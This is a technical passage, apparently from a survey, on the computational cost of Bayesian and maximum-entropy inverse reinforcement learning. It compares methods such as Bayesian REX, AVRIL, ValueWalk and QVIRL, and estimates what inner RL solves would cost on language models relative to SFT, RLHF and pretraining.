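Some shortcuts reduce the number of solves without eliminating them. Gaussian-process IRL, from 2011, was mainly designed to allow rewards that are not linear in hand-chosen features. Its prior, a Gaussian process, favours smooth functions that give similar rewards to similar situations. The method uses gradients to find the most probable reward, which avoids a long chain of samples, but each gradient still needs a solve. It also does not recover the full posterior, and Chan and van der Schaar point to the computation needed to invert large matrices. In a standard Gaussian process, ten times as many points require about a thousand times as much computation. A later method solves the RL problem for many rewards in advance and fits a joint density of rewards and demonstrations to the results, but Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 survey of earlier work describes it as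 limited to very small problems.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed $Q^*$ from the likelihood altogether. Their method, Bayesian REX, needs to know which of two demonstrations is better. If trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$, the likelihood contains the factor

$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}},$$

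where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory and $\beta$ is confidence in the labels. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it contains no optimal policy. The program only has to add up the rewards of trajectories it already has.

Brown and colleagues also made the reward fast to compute. They trained a neural network to describe each game screen by a short list of features, froze it, and sampled only the weights of the last linear layer. Because the features no longer change, the program can add them up once for each demonstration, and each proposal then takes one short weighted sum per demonstration. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop, about 3 milliseconds each. If each proposal required an hour of RL, the same number would take more than 11 years.

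This method needs extra data because someone or something has to rank the demonstrations. It also captures less of the uncertainty, because the posterior treats the frozen features as certain. If those features miss something that matters to the expert, no setting of the last layer can recover it. Brown and colleagues still used the posterior samples to put lower bounds on how well a policy performs and to detect policies that exploit errors in the learned reward. Training a policy on that reward still requires a separate RL run.

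### Learning the reward and the values together

Chan and van der Schaar kept ordinary demonstrations and gave up sampling. Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it is close to the posterior. One network gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution $q_\phi$ over the reward in each situation. A second network, $Q_\theta$, estimates action values. Training maximizes

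$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a') \in D} \Big[ \log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, \text{prior}\big) + \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big) \Big].$$

The first term raises the probability of the expert's actions, as behaviour cloning does. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third links the two networks by encouraging the reward implied by the Q-values, $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$, to be probable under $q_\phi$. Each gradient step updates both networks without an inner solve or rollouts.

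AVRIL's approximation is to learn a single $Q_\theta$ for the whole distribution of rewards, even though each candidate reward has its own optimal values. Chan and van der Schaar call this "theoretically suspect". In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random grids, and AVRIL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward only 52 per cent of the time. Such overconfidence defeats much of the purpose of a Bayesian method. AVRIL is a rival to Bajgar and colleagues' own method, but they tuned $\lambda$ in its favour. Too small a value returned the prior, and too large a value collapsed the posterior to a single estimate.

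### Sampling values and computing rewards

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the sampling but reverses the calculation. PolicyWalk proposes a reward and has to find the optimal values. ValueWalk proposes the values and reads off the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

If an action is worth 5, the best action in the next state is worth 4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward must be $5 - 0.99 \times 4 = 1.04$. The likelihood uses the proposed values, and the prior uses the rewards they imply, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient of the posterior to make distant proposals that still have a good chance of being accepted.

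Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with the original PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses HMC. The table gives seconds per effective sample, the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

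On a 12-by-12 grid, which has 144 states, the original PolicyWalk would take almost seven hours to produce 100 effective samples. Better proposals make it 13 times faster, and avoiding the inner solve makes it another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues collected a million PolicyWalk samples because consecutive samples were so similar, but only 1,000 from each of the other two methods.

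Sampling was still slow without the inner solve. On simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. The extra computation did improve the result, since ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to match the expert. The implied rewards were approximate in these tests because ValueWalk had no model of the environment and used the single next state observed after each action.

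The 2026 method, QVIRL, combines AVRIL's variational inference with ValueWalk's focus on values. Its network produces a joint Gaussian distribution over optimal values, and the same equation then gives the distribution over rewards. On the 100 random grids, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for ValueWalk. It also learned two Atari games from raw pixels. In Pong it scored 19.7, close to the 20.0 scored by IQ-Learn, a method that learns a single soft Q-function.

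QVIRL only approximates the posterior, because the largest of several Gaussian values is not itself Gaussian. It was less accurate in the tails: a policy trained for the worst tenth of rewards scored 49.7 with QVIRL and 62.1 with ValueWalk. Bajgar and colleagues also recommend adding data beyond the demonstrations, such as rollouts from the current policy, because uncertainty matters most in states the expert never visited. With this extra data, QVIRL still avoids the inner solve but has to sample.

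### Bayesian rewards for language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies AVRIL to text. Its method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), adds two outputs to a language model. One gives a value for each possible next token, and the other, a small reward head, gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward for the text so far. Only the reward head produces a distribution. All the model's weights, including those in the head, have single values.

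For reward modelling, Cai and colleagues used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and BART with 140 million. They also attached the reward head to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained both together. When AVA trains on demonstrations alone, it needs neither an inner solve nor rollouts, so its computation resembles that of SFT with an extra output. On a set of general instructions, a judge preferred the resulting model's answers 58 per cent of the time and an SFT model's answers 35 per cent of the time. The margin was much smaller on mathematics, at 47 to 43 per cent.

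A version trained on pairs of good and bad responses also did well as a reward model. With BART, it picked the more helpful response 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. With GPT-2 on harmlessness, the two performed almost equally. These scores measure how well the reward ranks responses, not whether its standard deviations are right. AVA also inherits AVRIL's single set of values, which probably caused the overconfidence on the grids. When Cai and colleagues later trained Llama 2 against the learned reward, they used only the mean, and that RL run required additional compute.

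*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) puts the distribution on the reward's weights instead. The researchers wanted to recover the objective behind a model trained with RL to avoid toxic language. For each prompt, they took a continuation of about 20 tokens from this model and another from the same model before RL, and treated the first as preferred. The reward is a weighted sum of frozen features from the language model, and the posterior is a Gaussian in which each weight varies independently.

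Bou and colleagues avoid the inner solve with two simplifications. They treat the whole continuation as one action with nothing after it, so its optimal value is just its reward, and they compare it with a single alternative instead of summing over all possible continuations. Fitting the posterior takes 3,000 small gradient steps in each of five rounds of data. The language models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, but the Bayesian part was always one linear layer. They used RL only before the inference, to create the expert models, and afterwards, to test the learned reward.

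The recovered reward ranked 75 per cent of toxicity pairs correctly with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter one. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the reward's variance, a measure of its uncertainty, separated the affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean reward alone scored about 0.7 at best.

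Their other evidence about uncertainty is weaker. They report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data, but in a linear model with independent weights the variance is a weighted squared distance, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. They also found a far narrower posterior after five rounds than after one, with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, so if both runs used the same pairs, the narrowing came from the approximation rather than from better evidence.

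Of the variational methods, QVIRL has the best record on calibration, but its tests go no further than Atari games, which have at most 18 actions. Its main approximation combines the values of the actions one at a time and needs the covariance between every pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 billion pairs at each position in a text. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler version that uses only the action with the highest mean. This version would avoid those pairs, and it worked well in most of their tests.

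## What would one inner solve cost on a language model?

On a language model, one inner solve is a complete RL run. In the worked example below, it takes about 270 times as many operations as an SFT run on the same model, and a thousand solves take about twice as many as pretraining that model on 2 trillion tokens. Published RL runs vary widely around this estimate, mostly because some are far longer than others.

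RL on language models usually maximizes a KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. This penalty plays the part of the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy IRL. If the reference model gave every token the same probability, the two would be equivalent, but an entropy bonus alone would push a language model towards random text.

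### One policy step, phase by phase

For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about $6N$ operations per token, because the backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. These estimates leave out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

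The $6N$ rule closely matches a published figure for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, puts GPT-3's pretraining at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), so the rule gives 3,646 petaflop/s-days.

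A policy step has four phases, here with a reward model of the same size as the policy.

1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, at $2N$ operations per token.
2. The reward model reads each response and scores it, at another $2N$.
3. The reference model computes the probability of each token for the KL penalty, at another $2N$.
4. A forward and a backward pass update the policy, at $6N$.

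The total is $12N$ operations per token, twice as many as in SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of the reasoning models R1-Zero and R1, divides its training system in nearly the same way. It adds a module for rewards that an ordinary program can compute, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one. Such rewards don't need the scoring pass, but IRL does, because the reward it learns is usually a neural network.

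The amount of compute also depends on the RL algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the reward from an unfinished response. A value model as large as the policy would add at least another $6N$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used, doesn't need a value model because it samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards with the group's average.

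### Why sampling takes longer than its operation count suggests

Sampling accounts for only a sixth of the $12N$ operations, but it can take most of the time. In training, the whole response already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in one pass. In sampling, each token depends on the ones before it, so a response of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes in sequence, and each pass has to read all the model's weights from memory.

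An H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second and read about $3 \times 10^{12}$ bytes a second from its memory. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so reading them takes about 4.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.014 milliseconds. A processor generating a single response therefore spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for data from memory.

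Generating many responses at once helps because they can share each reading of the weights. On these figures, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when about 330 responses are generated together. But each response needs its own store of intermediate results, which takes up memory and must be read at every token. Responses also differ in length, so processors may sit idle until the longest ones finish. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them, partly to finish the longest samples sooner.

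If sampling performs a tenth as many operations per second as the other phases, it takes two thirds of the total time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced the time processors spend waiting by running sampling and training simultaneously on separate groups of processors. The samplers receive new weights after each update and continue the responses they have already begun. The drawback is that some of the training text comes from slightly outdated versions of the policy.

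### Models in memory

An SFT run keeps one model in memory, while an RL run keeps up to four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and, with PPO, the value model. A model that only runs forward needs about 2 bytes per parameter, but a model in training needs about 16 in a common setup, because memory must also hold the gradients, a higher-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's two running averages.

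| Training run with 7-billion-parameter models | Models in training | Forward-only models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | 112 GB |
| RL with GRPO | policy | reference, reward | 140 GB |
| RL with PPO | policy, value | reference, reward | 252 GB |
| IRL with GRPO as the inner solver | policy, reward | reference | 238 GB |

These figures exclude the intermediate results of each pass. IRL needs more memory than RL with the same algorithm because it also trains the reward model. A program can reduce peak memory use by unloading models it isn't using, as DeepSeek's system does when each model's phase ends, but moving them out of the processors' memory takes extra time. OpenAI instead used 6-billion-parameter reward and value models, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because larger ones would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

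### A worked example

The example uses round numbers chosen for illustration:

- The policy, reference and reward models have 7 billion parameters each, and there is no value model.
- Each policy step uses 4,096 rollouts of 1,000 tokens, at $12N$ operations per token.
- An inner solve takes 500 policy steps.
- The SFT run for comparison uses 10,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens and goes through them three times.

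The count ignores prompts and assumes that every solve succeeds at the first attempt.

One policy step processes 4.1 million tokens at 84 billion operations per token, or $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The SFT run processes 15 million tokens at 42 billion operations per token, or $6.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. One policy step therefore takes more than half as many operations as the whole SFT run. Five hundred steps take $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 270 times as many as the SFT run.

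A full solve for each of 1,000 reward updates would take $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations in total. Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes $8.4 \times 10^{22}$, about half as many. Pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount used for Meta's Llama 3, takes $6.3 \times 10^{23}$, so the IRL run would need about a quarter of that. The policy would also generate 2 trillion tokens, as many as are used in the smaller pretraining run.

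The table gives the operations in the policy steps for other values of K and M.

| Reward updates (K) | M = 1 | M = 50 | M = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 30 | $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 1,000 | $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 10,000 | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |

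With a full solve for each reward update, 30 updates, the number in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, would take about 6 per cent as many operations as the smaller pretraining run. A Bayesian sampler that ran a full solve for each of 10,000 proposals would take 2.7 times as many operations as pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. With one policy step per reward update, 1,000 updates would take as many operations as two full solves, if the method still works with so little policy training.

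The table leaves out the reward steps. Suppose each one trains the reward model on the latest 4,096 rollouts and an equal amount of demonstration text. That is 8.2 million tokens at $6N$ operations per token, the same number of operations as one policy step. This is negligible next to an inner solve of 500 steps, but it doubles the total at M = 1. Training a new policy on the finished reward would add one more full solve, or $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A fully nested method can skip this if its last inner solve already produced a good enough policy.

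### What published runs cost

The InstructGPT paper reports that SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RL run took 60. RL therefore took 12 times as much compute as SFT, and 61 such RL runs would match the pretraining of GPT-3. The RL run had about 500 steps, like the worked example, but only 512 rollouts per step. The SFT run was also longer than the example's, with 16 passes over nearly 13,000 demonstrations.

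The factor of 12 probably overstates the compute used for RL itself. To keep the model from getting worse at other tasks, OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RL updates, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, this text accounts for about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. The published SFT figure is consistent with this assumption, since 16 passes at full context length would take 5.1 petaflop/s-days. The RL itself would then have taken about 9 petaflop/s-days, and around 400 such runs would match the compute used for pretraining.

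Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used both RL and SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single dataset to predict how people choose between gambles. RL took 80 hours on four H100s, or 320 processor-hours. SFT took about 5 hours on one A100, an older and slower processor. RL therefore used about 64 times as many processor-hours, and the gap in computation is larger still because the H100s are faster. Both methods trained about 1 per cent of the parameters, and their predictions were about equally accurate, though the RL model also wrote out its reasoning.

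The RL run also took far longer than its operation count implies. It sampled 12 responses to each of 13,102 problems in each of three passes, or about 470,000 responses, most of them probably between 500 and 650 tokens long. At $10N$ per token, since a simple formula supplied the reward, that comes to roughly $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than 2 per cent of what four H100s could in theory perform in 80 hours. Slow sampling, small batches and waiting between phases are likely causes. At the same rate, one inner solve in the worked example would take about 2,900 processor-hours, compared with 120 at 40 per cent of the theoretical speed.

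Some RL runs are much shorter. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback, PPO gave its best results after 40 to 80 steps. That took less than two hours on a machine with eight A100s, while SFT on 10,000 instructions took less than one. But responses can be at their best long before the policy is optimal for the learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A developer who wants a good model stops before that happens, but a nested IRL method has to keep going, because the next reward update depends on the behaviour that the current reward leads to, including any bad behaviour the update should correct.

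Reasoning models are at the other extreme. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The run took 101,000 processor-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A thousand such runs would cost $202 million and take more than 22 years on the same processors. R1 took 41,000 processor-hours, but it started from a model fine-tuned on examples that R1-Zero had helped to produce, so part of R1-Zero's cost should be counted toward R1 as well.

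Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's RL run took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. At that share, 27 inner solves would match the compute used for pretraining, compared with 61 for InstructGPT. They report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. If RL compute keeps growing faster than pretraining compute, it will take fewer solves to match a pretraining run, and at ten times R1-Zero's share it would take fewer than three. However, much of this growth comes from long chains of reasoning on hard problems, and an IRL method that learns from short demonstrations might not need such long runs.

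RL runs also fail. In early attempts by Zhu and colleagues, the model collapsed into predicting an even split for every gamble. They tried several other reward functions before they found that a normalization step in GRPO caused the collapse. Their pilot and control runs used about 2,500 H100-hours, almost eight times as many as the main run. A nested method would need hundreds or thousands of solves to succeed one after another, each with an untested reward.

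### How long is a full solve?

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 processor-hours. They describe the progress of such runs with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after compute $C$. It starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well.

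The curve shows why the end of an inner solve takes so much compute. In one of their comparisons, $B$ was 2.01 for their preferred method. With $B = 2$, a run needs 3 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ to make 90 per cent of the gain and about 10 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ to make 99 per cent. Each further tenfold reduction of the remaining gap multiplies the total compute by about 3.2, whereas on Abbeel and Ng's grid it adds only 230 sweeps. The curve and the grid are only loosely comparable, because the curve measures the share of problems solved and the grid calculation measures errors in value.

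More steps may not lead to the optimal policy. Khatri and colleagues found that different RL methods level off at different performance ceilings. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Without this change, a run could level off and appear to have converged while its policy was still well short of the best one. The gradient in maximum-entropy IRL is only guaranteed to be correct when the policy is optimal, so such a solver could give wrong reward updates however long it ran.

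### Why RLHF needs only one solve

Like Bayesian REX, RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit its reward to comparisons. The likelihood that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the rewards of those two responses, so it does not involve a policy.

A demonstration $y$ has a different likelihood. If the expert is optimal for the KL-regularized objective, its log-likelihood is

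$$\log \pi^*_r(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The sum runs over every possible response to the prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) present both likelihoods as models of choice. A labeller chooses between two responses, while an expert writing a demonstration chooses among all possible responses.

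The gradients show what this does to the compute. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the human's actual preference. The gradient for one comparison is

$$\nabla r(x,y_w) - \big[p\,\nabla r(x,y_w) + (1-p)\,\nabla r(x,y_l)\big] = (1-p)\big[\nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)\big].$$

As in maximum-entropy IRL, the gradient for a preference comparison is the reward gradient of the observed choice minus the average reward gradient over the possible choices, weighted by the model's probabilities. A comparison has only two possible choices, so a program can compute this average exactly. If the preferred response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the model gives the preferred response a probability $p$ of 0.73, so the update raises the first reward and lowers the second with a weight of $1 - p = 0.27$. For a demonstration, the average covers all possible responses, so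 a program has to estimate it from rollouts.

RLHF can therefore finish fitting the reward before it trains the policy. OpenAI fitted its reward model in a single pass over comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, taking about 520 gradient steps with 64 prompts per batch. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that this took $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The estimate counts one response per prompt, but labellers ranked four to nine. Even with nine, fitting the reward would take less than 0.5% of the operations used in the RL run.

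If each of those 520 steps had required its own RL run, as in fully nested IRL, the total would have been about 31,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Without the pretraining text in the RL updates, the total would have been about 1.3 times GPT-3's pretraining compute. RLHF made the same number of reward updates with one RL run. Direct preference optimization, a later method, also learns from comparisons but needs no RL run.

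The saving depends on having comparisons, so it isn't available when the only data are demonstrations, which is the case that IRL addresses. The operation count for fitting the reward leaves out sampling the responses and paying people to rank them. Zeng, Viano and colleagues say that demonstrations are typically more expensive to collect than comparisons, so the extra data may be affordable.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

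The comparisons also go out of date, because they cover responses from earlier models. As RL changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones people ranked, and the reward model may give high scores to responses people would dislike. Developers can sample responses from the latest policy, collect new rankings, refit the reward and rerun RL. Zeng, Viano and colleagues describe this kind of training as learning the reward and the policy "episodically".

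Each round adds another solve, so K is greater than 1. Five rounds, each with the compute published for InstructGPT, would take 300 petaflop/s-days, about 8 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. K stays small because each round can include hundreds of gradient steps on the reward before the policy has to change, and because people need time to rank new responses.

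## Does the structure of text generation make the inner problem easier?

Inner solves are shorter in text generation than in robotics because the effect of each action is certain, a program can return to any earlier point in a text, and pretraining supplies a good starting policy. In general, though, a language model still needs an inner solve whenever the reward changes.

The KL-regularized objective has an exact formula for its optimal policy, but it contains a sum over every possible response. The sum cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. It also cancels when the reward can be any function, but then IRL produces the same policy as SFT.

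### Known transitions

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out that known transitions let a program generate rollouts during training even when its demonstrations are fixed, using only compute and no learned model of the environment. Known transitions would also make ValueWalk's reward formula, which was only approximate on control tasks, exact on text.

But knowing the transitions does not reduce the number of states. On a road map, thousands of routes pass through the same junction, and the backward pass computes that junction's value once for all of them. In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so two texts that differ in one token can never lead to the same state. The states form a tree, and a backward pass would have to visit every possible response separately.

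### Starting from the expert's states

A program can return to any prefix of a response by loading its tokens, which the model then processes in one pass. If rollouts start at random points in the demonstrated responses, the model generates about half as many tokens as it would starting from the prompt.

In theory, the larger saving is in exploration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that standard IRL can need on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions with the environment, for $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps, just to find a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by no more than half the maximum possible return. If the problem is like a combination lock, where only the right sequence of actions earns a reward and wrong sequences give no hint, the learner has to guess among all the sequences, about a million for two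 actions and 20 steps.

The expert has already opened the lock, and the demonstrations record the states along the way. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm MMDP uses these states to work backwards. It places the learner at the expert's state for the last step and chooses a policy for that step alone. It then moves back one step, tries random actions there, follows the policy it has already chosen for the last step, and picks the policy whose results look most like the expert's. It repeats this until it reaches the first step. Each stage needs a number of interactions of order

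$$\frac{T^3 |A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed at that stage, $\delta$ the probability of failure, and $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ the numbers of candidate policies and rewards.

This is polynomial in $T$ and $|A|$ but still enormous for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 100 positions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first factor alone is $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, about 17,000 times the number of tokens Llama 3 was pretrained on. The $|A|^2$ probably comes from trying actions uniformly at random. If a pretrained model narrowed the choice to 20 plausible tokens at each position, the factor would fall to $4 \times 10^{10}$, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

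Resets also have a drawback, because an early mistake takes the learner to states the expert never visited, where it has had no practice. If the average error per stage is $\bar\epsilon$, the final policy can fall short of the expert's return by up to $\bar\epsilon T^2$, and Swamy and colleagues show that this bound is tight. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\bar\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 10 over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps it can reach 1,000, which is as large as the highest possible return.

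Behaviour cloning has the same worst-case bound and needs no rollouts. MMDP can still do better, because its rollouts show which mistakes matter. Suppose an agent moves along three rows and must avoid the bottom one, and the expert always stays in the middle. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, the safest first move is up. Behaviour cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle, but MMDP tries the first move together with the later policies and learns to go up.

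Text meets some of the assumptions behind these results better than others. Text generation can restart exactly from an expert's state, whereas a physical robot would have to be put back in position. But a dataset with one response per prompt supplies only the prefixes of that response, not all the states the expert might visit. The proofs also assume that the candidates include the expert's policy and the true reward, and no setting of a language model's weights is likely to reproduce a human writer's policy exactly. Swamy and colleagues say that similar bounds hold without this assumption.

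MMDP also produces a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for a language model. A second algorithm, NRMM, trains a single policy from the expert's states but has the same quadratic worst case. The practical version, FILTER, mixes expert states with ordinary starting states to limit the build-up of errors. It was more efficient than standard IRL on continuous control tasks, which are very different from text generation. All three methods make the policy search easier for a given reward, but they still require many reward updates.

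### A pretrained starting point

Pretraining reduces the same exploration problem. A policy that picks among 50,000 tokens at random would produce a particular 100-token response with probability about $10^{-470}$. If a pretrained model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces that response about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.95 per token, it takes about 170 attempts. Most prompts also have many good responses, so finding one often takes fewer attempts.

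The exponential lower bound therefore has little relevance to ordinary fine-tuning, because it applies to a learner that starts with no useful knowledge. It becomes relevant when the reward favours responses that the pretrained model almost never produces, such as a correct solution to a problem far beyond its ability.

### The optimal policy in closed form

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and this makes it possible to write down the optimum. For a single prompt, the objective is

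$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

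Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

In their tutorial on alignment, Zeng and colleagues caution that computing this policy requires a complete list of the available actions. Here an action is a whole response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, or about $10^{470}$. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{511}$.

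The numerator is easy to compute for any one response, since it takes one pass through the reference model and one through the reward model. Dividing one response's numerator by another's gives their relative probability, but computing either probability on its own requires $Z$. Generating text from $\pi^*$ is harder still, because choosing each token requires a similar sum over all the ways to continue each candidate prefix.

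Since $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model, it can be estimated from a sample of them, but the estimate can be far too low when high-reward responses are rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. Each rare response has a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so $Z$ is about 3.2 and the optimal policy produces these responses about 69 per cent of the time. A sample of 1,000 responses has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them. In that case, the estimate of $Z$ is 1 and the estimated policy is the same as the reference model.

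### A case with three responses

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to compute the sum exactly. It has one prompt with three possible responses, each with probability 1/3 under the reference model, and the only demonstration is the third response. Rewards must lie between 0 and a limit $R$. The calculations here use $R = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1.

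All rewards start at 0, so $Z = 1$ and the optimal policy is the reference model. The gradient of the demonstration's log-likelihood with respect to a response's reward is $(1 - p)/\beta$ for the demonstrated response and $-p/\beta$ for the others, where $p$ is the response's current probability. The three gradients are −0.333, −0.333 and 0.667. The first two rewards can't fall below 0, so only the third changes.

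| | First reward | After one update | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.667 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Partition function | 1 | 1.316 | 3.130 |
| Optimal policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.253, 0.253, 0.493 | 0.107, 0.107, 0.787 |
| Gradient for the third reward | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.213 |

Each inner solve takes three exponentials and a sum. The updates keep raising the third reward until it reaches the limit. The policy then gives the demonstration a probability of 0.787, whereas SFT would give it 1.

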